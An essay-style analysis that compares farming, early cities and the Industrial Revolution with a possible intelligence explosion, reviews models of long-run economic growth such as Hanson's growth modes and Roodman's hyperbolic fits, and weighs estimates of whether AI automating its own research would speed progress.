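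The change was slow, and much of it was accidental. The ears of wild wheat shatter when ripe and scatter their grain. A few plants carry a mutation that keeps the ear whole, and people who cut wheat with sickles collect a disproportionate share of their grain. If they sow that grain, the mutation spreads without anyone intending it. Gordon Hillman and Stuart Davies calculated in *Measured domestication rates in wild wheats and barley under primitive cultivation* (1990) that this could have taken less than two centuries. But Ken-ichi Tanno and George Willcox compared ancient ears from several sites in *How Fast Was Wild Wheat Domesticated?* (2006) and concluded that it actually took more than a thousand years.

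Farming fed more people but apparently did not improve their diet. For *Paleopathology at the Origins of Agriculture* (1984), Mark Cohen and George Armelagos asked specialists around the world to compare the skeletons of foragers with those of the farmers who followed them. Health declined in 19 of the 21 societies. The farmers' teeth and bones showed more signs of decay, infection and poor nutrition. A diet based on one or two crops lacks some nutrients, a failed harvest means hunger, and disease spreads easily in crowded villages.

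In *The Osteological Paradox* (1992), James Wood and colleagues warned that such comparisons can mislead. A disease takes time to mark bone, so a skeleton with lesions may belong to someone strong enough to survive for years, while one without lesions may belong to someone who died within a week of falling ill. The people in a cemetery are also not a fair sample of those who were alive at the time.

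Later tests mostly support Cohen and Armelagos, though less strongly than the original count suggests. *Stature and robusticity during the agricultural transition* (Amanda Mummert and colleagues, 2011) reviewed studies published since 1984 and found that most reported a fall in adult height. Armelagos was a co-author, so this was not a fully independent check. Height also depends on genes, and the farmers of Europe were largely a different people from the foragers before them. To account for this, *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation* (Stephanie Marciniak and colleagues, 2022) compared the heights of 167 ancient Europeans with the heights their DNA predicted. Measured against these predictions, early farmers were nearly 4 centimetres shorter than earlier foragers. After a further correction for ancestry, the gap was under 3 centimetres, small enough to be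 due to chance.

Farming made people shorter and sicker, but probably nobody ever faced a choice between that life and a healthier one. Each step, such as sowing a little more or staying longer by the field, made sense at the time. Settled women could have children closer together, and after a few generations there were too many people for the wild food nearby to support. A village could not then go back to foraging unless most of its people left or starved.

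Foragers who never took up farming often fared worse still. Ancient DNA shows that farmers whose ancestors came from around the Aegean reached Britain about 6,000 years ago, and that the foragers already there contributed very little ancestry to the later population (Selina Brace and colleagues, *Ancient genomes indicate population replacement in Early Neolithic Britain*, 2019). Denmark's population changed just as abruptly at about the same time (Morten Allentoft and colleagues, *100 ancient genomes show repeated population turnovers in Neolithic Denmark*, 2024). About a thousand years later, newcomers with ancestry from the eastern steppe largely replaced Denmark's farmers in turn.

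Farmers did not replace foragers everywhere. In central Anatolia the first farmers descended mainly from local foragers, as Michal Feldman and colleagues (2019) found in *Late Pleistocene human genome suggests a local origin for the first farmers of central Anatolia*. DNA also cannot show how a population disappeared. Killing and disease may both have played a part, but faster population growth among farmers could explain much of the replacement. A population that grows by half a per cent a year is twelve times as large after 500 years, so neighbours whose numbers stay level become a small minority even without any fighting.

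Farming is most useful as a guide to the gains and losses an intelligence explosion might bring. It increased the population enormously while probably making the average person's health worse, so a rise in total output after an intelligence explosion would not show that people were better off. People who had taken no part in the change to farming lost the most. Farming is a poor guide to speed, because domesticating wheat depended on mutations in the plant, while an intelligence explosion would run on computers.

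### Cities and what they do to output

The first large cities grew up in southern Mesopotamia. By about 5,200 years ago Uruk, in what is now Iraq, had tens of thousands of inhabitants and clerks who pressed signs into clay, mainly to keep accounts of grain, beer, sheep and workers. In *The Urban Revolution* (1950), the archaeologist V. Gordon Childe listed ten features that set cities apart from villages, including full-time specialists, monumental buildings, writing, long-distance trade and a ruling class. He attributed the change to a surplus of food. Once farmers grew more than they ate, and priests or kings could collect the surplus, some people could spend their lives as smiths, scribes or soldiers.

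James Scott, a political scientist, put more emphasis on how the surplus was collected. In *Against the Grain* (2017) he pointed out that people in Mesopotamia had crops and permanent villages some four thousand years before they had states, so a surplus alone did not lead to a state. He thought grain made the difference because it suits a tax collector. It ripens above ground and all at once, and it is easy to measure, store and carry. Early states relied heavily on forced labour, and Scott suggested that their walls kept taxpayers in as well as raiders out. The collapse of a state, which historians tend to describe as a dark age, may have been a relief to many of its subjects.

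Scott's account of ordinary people is partly guesswork, since those who ran away from a state left few records. But he seems right that the features on Childe's list need not appear together. About 6,000 years ago, people in what is now Ukraine built settlements covering hundreds of hectares, apparently without palaces or writing. The Incas ran an empire using knotted cords instead of writing. So someone who knew that large settlements were coming could not have deduced from that alone that they would have kings and clerks.

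In *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities*, Luís Bettencourt and colleagues (2007) measured how wages, crime, roads and other features of modern cities change with population. They fitted the formula Y = Y₀ × N^β, where Y is a total for the whole city, such as wages or miles of road, N is the city's population and Y₀ is a constant. If the exponent β equals 1, the total grows in proportion to population. If β is above 1, larger cities have more per head. They found exponents of 1.12 for total wages and 1.27 for new patents in the United States, 1.15 for economic output in China, and 1.16 for serious crime. The exponent for road surface in German cities was 0.83, meaning that larger cities have less road per head, because more residents share the streets.

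With an exponent of 1.15, a city twice as large produces 2^1.15, or about 2.22, times as much, so output per head is 11 per cent higher. A city ten times as large produces 41 per cent more per head, and a city would have to be about a hundred times as large to double output per head. These gains are modest compared with what people usually expect of an intelligence explosion.

In the same paper, Bettencourt and colleagues supposed that a city spends its output on maintaining itself and on growing. Growth eventually stops if β is below 1, but if β is above 1, each gain in size speeds up the next, and the city's size in the equation becomes infinite at a finite date. This is a singularity in the mathematical sense, which Vinge's argument does not require. Since no city can grow to infinite size, they argued that only a major innovation can reset the process before resources run out, and that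 each reset has to come sooner than the last.

It depends on the formula being right, which has been questioned by Shalizi, who later argued alongside Farrell that large models are a cultural technology. In *Scaling and Hierarchy in Urban Economies* (2011), he reanalysed data for American cities and found that the data could not be used to distinguish the formula from others, including one in which output per head rises with the logarithm of population. Under that rule, growth would still speed up but would not become infinite at a finite date. He also found that size explained little of the difference between cities, and that its remaining effect came from specialist, high-earning industries that cluster in large cities. Moving to a large city may therefore do less for a worker than the raw exponent suggests.

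Cities brought many minds into contact. Of the changes on Vinge's list, this is perhaps the closest to his idea that large networks might "wake up" together with their users. But cities took thousands of years to spread, and the minds in them remained human. The gains went first to those who controlled the granaries. If Scott is right, how rulers could collect the surplus mattered as much as its size, and the same may be true of whatever machines produce.

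### Could a forager have understood a city?

A forager 12,000 years ago had much the same brain as people today. Someone describing Uruk to her could start with the season when many bands camped together, which she probably knew, and ask her to imagine that the camp never broke up. If she asked what everyone ate, she would probably be appalled to hear that people outside the camp grew the food and armed men took a share of it, but she would understand. Writing could be explained to her starting from notches on a stick. The hardest thing to explain might be how thousands of strangers could live side by side without constant fighting, which historians have not fully explained either.

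A case from California comes close to a real test. In 1911 a man known as Ishi, the last known survivor of the Yahi, came out of the hills near Oroville after decades in hiding from the settlers who had killed most of his people. He lived at a museum in San Francisco until his death in 1916. There he learned some English, rode the streetcars, earned wages as a janitor and taught anthropologists his language and crafts. The test is imperfect because he saw a city instead of hearing about one beforehand, and he was only one man. Still, he learned to live and work in a city within five years, which a goldfish could not have done.

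Vinge's first premise therefore seems to hold for cities and farming, but it may fail for fire. The listener would have been *Homo erectus*, which had a brain about two-thirds the size of a modern one and perhaps no language. Someone could have shown it how to carry a burning branch, but could not have explained that cooking might change the bodies and minds of its descendants over thousands of generations. By Vinge's test, fire may belong with the rise of humankind rather than with the printing press.

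Changes that people could understand in advance could still harm them. The foragers of Denmark lived within reach of farming villages for more than a thousand years and could walk south to see farming for themselves, but farmers still replaced them.

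## The Industrial Revolution and the record of economic growth

Farming, cities and printing all changed how people lived, but not all of them changed how fast the world economy grew. Farming sped up growth by a large factor, and so did the Industrial Revolution, which began in Britain in the eighteenth century. The strongest case for treating history as a guide to an intelligence explosion is that world growth has sped up enormously at least twice, so it may do so again, and machines that can do the work of human minds are a plausible cause. This argument doesn't depend on what anyone could have explained to a forager.

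### Three growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson quantified this argument in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, last revised December 2000), using estimates of world product (the value of everything people produce in a year) that go back two million years. He described this history as a sequence of growth modes, long periods in which the economy grows exponentially, doubling at roughly regular intervals. He later presented the idea to general readers in *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008).

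The doubling time for foragers comes from population, because for most of history extra output fed more people rather than feeding people better. The human population grew about 400-fold, from about 10,000 early humans two million years ago to about 4 million people when farming began. That is between eight and nine doublings, so each took around 230,000 years, which Hanson rounds to a quarter of a million. The farming population then doubled about every 900 years. Under industry, the world economy has come to double about every 15 years. Farming growth was therefore roughly 250 times as fast as foraging growth, and industrial growth was 60 times as fast as farming growth.

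The earlier paper joins the modes with a formula that allows a changeover to be sudden or gradual:

total output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x is the output of the old mode and y the output of the new one. If a is large, the total stays close to the larger of the two, so growth changes abruptly when the new mode overtakes the old. If a is close to zero, the change is very slow. Hanson's best fit had a = 2.4 for the arrival of farming and a = 0.094 for the arrival of industry. He suggests that farmers and foragers competed for the same land, whereas better farming freed workers for industry, and industry in turn improved farming. In this version of the model, the change to industry was still going on in 2000, and the industrial doubling time would eventually fall to 6.3 years.

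| Growth mode | Doubling time, 2008 article | Speed-up over the mode before | Doubling time, 2000 draft | Speed-up over the mode before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | about 250,000 years | – | 224,000 years | – |
| Farming | about 900 years | about 250 times | 909 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | about 15 years | about 60 times | 6.3 years | about 140 times |

Very few inventions matter on this scale. Hanson considers fire, writing, computers and plastics far less potent than whatever led to farming and industry. He would therefore agree with Vinge that fire is the wrong comparison for the Singularity, and presumably that printing is too, but he would disagree with Vinge about farming.

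### The next mode

If a third speed-up resembled the first two, industrial growth would become between 60 and 250 times faster. The economy's doubling time would fall from 15 years to between three months and about 22 days, so it would grow between 16-fold and about 100,000-fold in a year.

The 2008 article gives a shorter range, "from a week to a month", which does not follow from a doubling time of 15 years. The earlier paper's doubling time of 6.3 years gives roughly that range, between nine days and five and a half weeks. The May 2000 draft gives a narrower range of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks, while the abstract of the December 2000 version says only that the time might be a matter of days.

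Hanson is less sure when this would happen. By his count in 2008, the economy had doubled nine times under foraging, seven times under farming and ten times so far under industry, so if each mode lasts for a similar number of doublings, the next one is overdue. He also considered the brain size of animals, which doubled 16 times between the Cambrian explosion and the appearance of humans. If industry also lasts for 16 doublings, the next mode would arrive around 2075.

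People living through the change might get little warning. If it were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, in proportion to the speeds involved, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of when growth first noticeably departed from normal. Within two more years it might grow a millionfold.

Hanson argued that improving a single sector could not cause this. Farming, energy, transport and construction each make up a small part of a rich economy, and even very advanced nanotechnology would mainly cut the cost of capital in manufacturing, which was less than 10 per cent of American output. But wages make up about two-thirds of all income in rich countries, so a cheap substitute for human labour would affect nearly everything. He thought the most likely substitute was a brain emulation, a computer model of a particular person's brain that behaves as that person would. Firms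 could copy such workers far faster than people can raise and educate a child, and the cost of a worker would fall as fast as the cost of computing. A faster-growing economy would also spend more on improving computers.

By Hanson's reasoning, a new growth mode could begin without a machine more intelligent than a person, and so without an intelligence explosion or a Singularity in Vinge's sense. The difference is easy to miss because Hanson uses the word "singularity" for any such break in the growth trend.

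He tested his method by fitting it to the data up to 1900 and forecasting the twentieth century. The simpler of his two models, a sum of four exponential curves, predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000; actual growth was 37-fold. His preferred model predicted only 22-fold growth, because it dated the transition to industry 40 years later than it did when fitted to the full data. But industry was well under way by 1900, so neither result shows whether the method can predict a new growth mode.

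A harder test is to forecast industrial growth from the year 1700, knowing only about the change from foraging to farming. That change made the economy double about 250 times as fast. A forecaster who expected the same speedup again would have divided farming's doubling time of 900 years by 250 and predicted a doubling about every three and a half years, four times as fast as the growth that followed. If she had expected farming to last for as many doublings as foraging, she would have put the change to industry more than a thousand years too late. Her forecast of the speed would still have been much better than a forecast that output would go on doubling every 900 years.

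Hanson's 2008 article, as printed, opens with the claim that a change more dramatic than the Industrial Revolution will come within our grandchildren's time. This record doesn't justify that much confidence. Hanson wrote on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that the opening was a bit too bold and that his last draft had said only that such a change might come.

### Growth that heads for infinity

Other researchers read the same record as one process that has been speeding up all along, with farming and industry as bumps on the curve. They describe it with the equation

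dY/dt = kY^(1+b)

In the equation dY/dt = kY^(1+b), Y is the size of the economy or the population, dY/dt is how much it grows per year, and k and b are constants. Dividing both sides by Y gives the growth rate, kY^b. If b is zero, the growth rate is the same at every size, and growth is exponential. If b is positive, the growth rate rises with size, and growth is hyperbolic.

Hyperbolic growth reaches infinity at a finite date. In the simplest case, b = 1, an economy's growth rate doubles when its size doubles, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 20 years, the next ones take 10, 5, 2.5 and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit into 40 years, because each one takes half of the remaining time, so Y passes every finite number before then. A smaller b only delays the date. With b = 0.5, the doublings take 20, 14, 10 years and so on, which adds up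 to about 68 years. Bettencourt and colleagues found the same mathematics when they modelled the growth of cities.

Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot brought this paradox to wide attention in the journal *Science* in 1960. As Roodman (2020) recounts in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, they fitted the equation to 2,000 years of world population and found that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. They apparently chose the day as a joke, but their argument was serious. If people had no effect on one another, two groups that each grew by 1 per cent a year would still grow by 1 per cent when combined, so the size of a population would not affect its growth rate. But people copy one another's inventions, so a large population may grow faster than a small one.

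In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer extended the population series to a million years and estimated b at 1.22, using data up to 1960. Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette fitted similar curves to population and output in 2001. They took the point where the curves become infinite as a sign that an abrupt change of regime is coming, like water turning to steam, and did not think any real quantity would become infinite.

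David Roodman, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), made the most careful version. His series for world output starts in 10,000 BC at $1.6 billion, which is 4 million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400 a year, and ends in 2019 at about $74 trillion. Plagues, wars and lucky inventions can push output off its trend for centuries, so he added a random shock at every moment, and the fitted model produces many possible histories instead of one. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), his less technical account, plots 20 of them. In one, output reaches infinity by 3000 BC, while in others it has not done so by AD 5000.

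Roodman estimated b at 0.55. Starting from the output of 2019, practically every simulated history reaches infinity, half of them by 2047. He had hoped that the random shocks would make infinity possible but not inevitable.

Actual growth has already fallen behind that curve. Without the random shocks, an economy with b = 0.55 that reaches infinity in 2047 would have been growing by 6 to 7 per cent a year in 2019. Real output had taken 19 years to double, which implies average growth of less than 4 per cent a year. Roodman found the same shortfall when he compared each data point since 1990 with what the model would have predicted from earlier data.

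For the nineteenth century, the model instead predicted too little growth. When it was fitted to data up to 1700, only about one in 20 simulated histories had output as high as the actual level in 1820, and output was again higher than expected in 1870 and 1913. Roodman concluded that the growth of that century broke with the past. This favours Hanson, since a model of one smooth process with random shocks should not underestimate output three times in a row.

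### More people, more ideas

Without a reason for growth to rise with size, hyperbolic growth would be only a curve fitted to data. The usual explanation is a feedback loop between people and ideas. A larger population contains more people who might invent a better plough. Any number of people can use the same idea at once, unlike a field, so one inventor can raise the output of everyone who hears of it. The extra food then supports a larger population, which produces more ideas.

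Roodman gives an example that includes machines and skills as well as people. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology and produces one unit of output a year. Over a generation, its people reinvest enough to double all four. Doubling the labour, capital and skills doubles output, because it is like adding a second copy of the economy, and doubling the technology doubles output again, to 4. The next generation has four times as much to reinvest, so each input rises by 4 units instead of 1, from 2 to 6. Tripling the inputs multiplies output by nine, to 36, compared with a fourfold increase in the first generation, although people reinvested the same share both times.

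Standard growth theory avoids this result by assumption. In Robert Solow's Nobel-winning model, technology improves at a fixed rate regardless of how rich the society is, and the economy settles into steady growth. Solow dismissed models that reach infinity, joking that it is one thing to say a quantity will eventually exceed any bound and another to say it will do so "before Christmas". Roodman answers that societies do spend more on research as they get richer, and that once a model allows for this, steady growth almost never occurs. On his account, the acceleration of the last ten thousand years is easier to explain than the steady growth of the last two hundred.

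The loop broke at the step where better ideas lead to more people. Until about 1800, better techniques mostly led to larger populations. In the twentieth century, families in most of the world grew richer and had fewer children. Worldwide births per woman fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s. Population growth peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half. Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex post *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled* (2019) plots the doubling time of the world economy and finds it falling along a nearly straight line that would have reached zero early in the twenty-first century.

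This is why economists who take hyperbolic growth seriously are interested in AI. If machines could do research, people could use extra output to build more machine researchers, which would restore the feedback loop between output and research without population growth. A report for Open Philanthropy found that economic trends don't rule out transformative AI this century, and that on one plausible economic view, sufficiently advanced AI would cause explosive growth. But machines would have to do nearly all of the research, because otherwise human researchers would still limit the pace.

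Ideas may also be getting harder to find. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues showed in 2020 that each advance in fields such as computer chips takes more research than the last. This slows the loop but doesn't necessarily stop it, because a larger economy can pay for more research. In Roodman's model, an exponent measures how much each advance hinders the next. The American data that Bloom and colleagues used imply a value of about −3, and in one of Roodman's examples growth remains explosive down to −9.

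Running out of natural resources could do more damage. When Roodman added them to his simulation and let production use them up, output shot upwards and then collapsed. He takes the infinities in his model as evidence that the world economy is unstable, not that output must keep rising.

### How reliable is the record?

Hanson's forecast rests on two speed-ups, too few to show how much such events vary. His third case, the growth of animal brains, is not a measure of economic output. The hyperbolic reading seems better supported because it uses every data point, but nobody measured most of those points.

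Nearly all the ancient figures come from the same few books. The economic historian Brad DeLong, whose series Hanson used, explains in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.-Present* that he multiplied Kremer's population figures by income estimates that put most people near subsistence. Kremer took his figures for 10,000 BC onwards largely from the *Atlas of World Population History* (1978) by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who admitted that they had occasionally "pulled numbers out of the sky." What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) notes that Angus Maddison, who compiled the main alternative series, also drew heavily on McEvedy and Jones for dates before 1500. Most long-run estimates agree, which DeLong found reassuring, but they would also agree if their compilers had copied one another.

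In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), the researcher Ben Garfinkel traced Kremer's estimates for the years between 10,000 and 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. He also looked at newer archaeological series, some of which estimate population from the number of radiocarbon-dated finds. He found "very little empirical support" for steady acceleration before the Industrial Revolution. When he fitted the growth equation to population data up to 1700, b came out between −0.2 and 0.5. That range includes zero, so even if the old figures were accurate, they would be compatible with ordinary exponential growth.

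Garfinkel thinks it at least as likely that growth changed once, over a few centuries, for reasons specific to that time. Farming societies got nearly all their energy from plants and muscles, taught few people to read and did almost no organised research. Chance may have helped too, since potatoes and maize reached Europe and Asia from the Americas after 1500 and fed a surge in population that might look like the early part of a hyperbolic curve. If the Industrial Revolution was a single event, there is much less reason to expect another.

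Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, replied that some acceleration must have occurred before 1700. Population grew about fivefold between AD 1 and 1700. If it had grown at that rate from 10,000 BC, it would have increased 13,000-fold by AD 1, far more than errors in the ancient figures could explain. But Christiano conceded that the calculation is very sensitive to the estimate for AD 1. If population only doubled between AD 1 and 1500, the same calculation gives a 100-fold increase from 10,000 BC to AD 1, which is quite believable and so no longer evidence of acceleration.

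They also disagreed about which account needs less proof. Hanson's modes fit the data with an average error of 1.7 per cent, against 10 per cent for his best hyperbola, in which the economy became infinite in 2004. But his modes have eight adjustable parameters, compared with two or three for a hyperbola. Christiano therefore prefers the smoother curve unless there are good data against it. Garfinkel gives more weight to historians, who describe foraging, farming and industrial societies as growing for different reasons. He doubts that one equation could cover all three, though he concluded that the two accounts are comparably plausible. In *A note on historical economic growth*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky leans slightly towards Christiano's view and calls the data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth.

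Garfinkel's doubts about the ancient figures seem justified. They weaken the hyperbolic forecast, especially its date, far more than the simpler claim that growth has sped up before. Economists have fairly good evidence that output grew much faster after 1800 than before 1500, and it's hard to see how foragers could have doubled their numbers every 900 years for long without filling the world. Christiano said he wanted the record to support only a "maybe, maybe not" about another acceleration, which is already very different from assuming that growth will stay at 3 per cent.

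Whether growth speeds up smoothly or in steps may also matter less than the argument suggests. Roodman pointed out in the same discussion that a series of ever faster growth modes would lead to a singularity too, since a mode in which the economy doubles in weeks could end within a year or so and be followed by an even faster one. Smooth acceleration would give more warning, because growth rates would rise for decades. A new mode would start as a small, fast-growing part of the economy and would hardly affect total growth until that part was large. One participant in the discussion imagined an automated sector that doubles every year or two. By the time it made up a tenth of the economy, it would be adding about five percentage points to annual growth, and a year or two later about ten.

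More recent work questions whether even modern growth is exponential. In *Additive Growth* (2023), Thomas Philippon found that total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, rises by a fixed amount each year, not a fixed percentage. If productivity starts at 100 and gains 2 points a year, growth is 2 per cent at first but only 1 per cent once productivity reaches 200. In *Is Growth Additive?* (2026), Jones, López-Salido and Philippon report the same pattern across countries and periods, and that professional forecasters' predictions also fit it.

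If they are right, a more productive economy does not make larger improvements, so the feedback loop between output and ideas is weaker than hyperbolic models require. But Philippon also found that the yearly gain increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. That looks rather like a mild version of Hanson's sequence, with growth rates falling slowly between the jumps. AI might or might not produce another jump, but this pattern is no reason to expect one as large as Hanson's.

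### The view that the Singularity has already happened

Some writers accept that the Industrial Revolution resembles the Singularity but conclude that the Singularity is over. In a blog post, *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), Shalizi dated its end to 1918 and argued that what people expect from a Singularity had already happened. In his account, technology had grown exponentially and in ways that even geniuses failed to predict. Human life, thought and social organisation had changed beyond recognition, and railways and telegraphs had removed old limits of distance and time. He thought the nineteenth century had also built vast inhuman systems that process information and control people, and he gave the market as an example in a passage that The New Atlantis quotes.

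The science fiction writer Terry Bisson made a similar case from his mother's life in an editorial for the magazine Postscripts. She was born in a small Kentucky town, an overnight steamboat trip from the nearest city. As a girl she knew of the singer Caruso only from newspapers, until a record of his voice arrived by boat. She lived to fly to New York in three hours and take a call from her daughter in Thailand. Bisson thinks progress follows an S-curve that rose steeply around 1900 and has been flattening since. He thinks people mistake refinements of things his mother had already seen for an approaching Singularity. In his view, the iPod was implicit in the wind-up record player, and the 777 in the DC-3.

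Both writers are persuasive about how much changed. The industrial age has a fair claim to be a singularity in von Neumann's older sense of the word. It doesn't meet Vinge's definition, because it produced no mind that surpassed humans. The markets and bureaucracies Shalizi describes handle more information than any person can, but they are made up of people and do badly at many things a child does easily.

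Bisson's story also supports Vinge's first premise. A person in 1900 could have understood a description of the telephone, the aeroplane and the supermarket, and Bisson's mother learned to use all of them. Near the end of her life, when her mind had wandered back to her childhood, he drove her along a bypass lined with neon signs. She asked, "What happened here?", and he could have explained it to her.

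The flattening of Bisson's S-curve is harder to judge. Growth in the richest countries has held steady or slowed for decades, as the curve would suggest, but earlier slowdowns ended in new bursts of invention. His confidence that this slowdown will last depends on his claim that computers only store human memory and arithmetic and will never give people any information they were not instructed to give. The record of past growth cannot settle that claim, which is a forecast about what machines can do.

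## Whether AI is a tool or an inventor

People did the inventing before and after every change described so far. Books helped people think of better machines, and steam engines powered the workshops that made those machines, but neither could invent. AI may be different because it could take over the inventing, which Good's intelligence explosion requires.

I. J. Good left out that inventors usually find the easy improvements first, so each generation of machines would face a harder design problem than the last. Progress would speed up only if the machines improved faster than the problems got harder.

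### A feedback loop with a threshold

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson for the think tank Forethought, gives a toy example. A company has a fixed stock of computers, enough to run one artificial researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers make the software twice as efficient, so the same computers can then run two researchers. Suppose the next doubling of efficiency takes six papers and the one after that takes 18. The three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress fizzles out. Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers, and each later doubling takes one and a half times as many papers as the one before. The doublings then take 2 months, 1.5 months, just over a month and so on, and efficiency would become infinite after eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both versions, but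 progress speeds up only if each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the one before.

More generally, let R be cumulative research, meaning all the research that anyone has done so far. Let S be the level of the software, measured by how much research the AI can do on a fixed set of computers. Assume that

S = R^r

so that r is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research. Once AI does all the research, R grows at a rate proportional to S:

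dR/dt = kS = kR^r

where k is a constant. To double R, the machines have to do as much research as everyone before them did. The next doubling takes twice as much research, but by then the machines work 2^r times as fast, so it lasts 2/2^r, or 2^(1−r), times as long. If r equals 1, all doublings last equally long and growth is exponential. If r is below 1, each doubling lasts longer than the last. If r is above 1, each is shorter and growth is hyperbolic, like the curves that Roodman fitted to the world economy.

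Eth and Davidson count doublings of software instead. Software doubles once for every 1/r doublings of research, so each software doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The table shows both counts, assuming the first doubling takes 30 days.

| Value of r | What doubles | Each doubling compared with the last | First four doublings, in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Research (R) | 23% longer | 30, 37, 45, 56 |
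| 0.7 | Software (S) | 35% longer | 30, 40, 54, 73 |
| 1.2 | Research (R) | 13% shorter | 30, 26, 23, 20 |
| 1.2 | Software (S) | 11% shorter | 30, 27, 24, 21 |

With r at 1.2, research would in theory double infinitely many times in about 232 days. In practice, growth would stay finite because r would fall as the software approached physical limits, but nobody knows how far off those limits are. Even with r at 0.7, software would improve about 30-fold in the first ten months. Eth and Davidson think that is very roughly as fast as the best AI systems improve now, when they also benefit from more and better hardware.

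### What value r might have

Researchers can't yet observe r for automated research, but they can count how many times software has doubled for each doubling of human research effort, and assume the ratio will be similar when machines do the work. Eth and Davidson concluded that r was probably above 1.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, made a more detailed estimate. They started from a study of computer vision, in which the efficiency of training doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of the number of researchers. They then adjusted that figure five times:

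- up to 2.8, because more efficient training also allows more capable models;
- up to 4, because developers also improve models after the main training, for example with better prompts;
- down to 3, because a fixed stock of computers would limit experiments;
- down to 1.7, because researchers in the past found easy improvements at each new scale of hardware, and the scale would stop growing;
- down to 1.2, because returns will probably have worsened by the time AI takes over the research.

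They put the range at 0.4 to 3.6 and see about a 60 per cent chance that progress would speed up, at least at first. They call the exercise a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in its exact numbers.

That seems the right attitude. They had two kinds of evidence for the first adjustment. Small machine-learning experiments suggested multiplying by 1.7, and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5. They gave more weight to the experiments but settled on 2. With 1.7, the same adjustments would have ended at about 1.0, which is the threshold. The 60 per cent follows from the range they chose and adds no evidence. So the estimate shows little more than that r could plausibly be above 1.

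The pace of progress would also depend on the initial speed-up from automation. Davidson and Houlden guess that software would at first progress eight times as fast as in recent years, with a range of 2 to 32. Combining this with r and with guesses about the physical limits, they estimate about a 60 per cent chance of more than three years of AI progress within one year, and about a 20 per cent chance of more than ten.

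### Computing power and slow experiments

AI research consists largely of experiments that need computers. By one estimate, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, used about 90 per cent of its research and development computing power in 2024 for experiments and only 10 per cent for the final training of its models. If a company added a million artificial researchers but no computers, most of them might have to wait to run their experiments.

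Davidson and Houlden allow for some of this. They define full automation as replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that each think 30 times as fast, which is 900 times as much thinking. Under their middle assumptions, progress speeds up only about 15-fold, because computing power stays fixed and researchers working in parallel get in one another's way. But their formula still assumes that more thinking can always partly make up for a shortage of computing power. If research needs ideas and experiments in fixed proportions, as haulage needs drivers and lorries, extra researchers are useless beyond a certain number.

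The evidence on how far researchers and computing power can replace each other is poor. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this using changes in the relative prices of the two, but got inconclusive results. In interviews for the forecast *AI 2027*, AI researchers guessed that with a tenth of their computing power they would progress 40 per cent more slowly. If they are right, they could manage with much less computing power, but they had never worked in that situation. The stock of computers will not stay fixed in practice, either. The world's total AI chip capacity has recently grown about 3.3-fold a year.

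Many past improvements in software worked much better on large systems than on small ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case in which a better algorithm adds nothing until the company has enough computers to exploit it. In that case, automated researchers with a fixed number of computers would soon run out of useful discoveries. But companies may have found mainly large-scale improvements because they looked for those, expecting to buy more computers.

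Experiments also take time. Training a new generation of AI can take months, whereas the doublings in the table soon take less than four weeks. Eth and Davidson reply that more efficient software also shortens training. It does, but a company that makes training twice as efficient can train the same model in half the time or a better one in the usual time, and can't use the whole gain for both. Davidson and Houlden ran a version of their model in which part of the progress goes toward faster training, and their main conclusion still held.

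Uneven progress could also stop the loop. Suppose training a model requires two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI makes that process almost free, the total cost falls by only about half. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up and then stalls until AI can help with whatever is left.

### Better engineers and harder tasks

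Robin Hanson made an early version of the argument from difficulty in a 1998 comment on Vinge's essay. He pointed out that computers had made engineers much "smarter" for decades without making chips improve any faster, because design tasks had become harder too. He argued that education works the same way. Students learn how to learn, but teachers cover the most valuable ideas first, so the benefit of further schooling eventually falls instead of exploding.

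Hanson was right that the tasks got harder. According to Bloom and colleagues, doubling the density of a computer chip took about 18 times as much research in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. But density had doubled about 20 times over that period, while research effort had doubled only about four times, so r for chips was roughly 5, far above the threshold. There was still no runaway growth in chip density, because the feedback from better chips to chip design was weak. Denser chips gave engineers better tools, but doubling the density did not double the amount of engineering. Hanson's example is therefore weak evidence about a case in which the product, rather than a human, does the engineering.

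Printing also had a loop of this kind. Books taught arithmetic, navigation and mechanics to people who would never have met a teacher, and some of those readers became inventors. Cunningham and colleagues note that nearly every technology feeds back into its own improvement in some way. They avoid the term "recursive self-improvement" because some people use it for any such feedback and others only for full automation. They ask instead whether AI progress could keep speeding up without an increase in human researchers or other outside inputs.

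By this measure, AI differs from printing in degree, but a difference in degree can still produce opposite results. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of the feedback with how quickly research gets harder, and calls the result a reproduction number, a term from epidemiology. A disease dies out if each patient infects 0.9 others on average and spreads if each infects 1.1, even though the two viruses may be almost identical.

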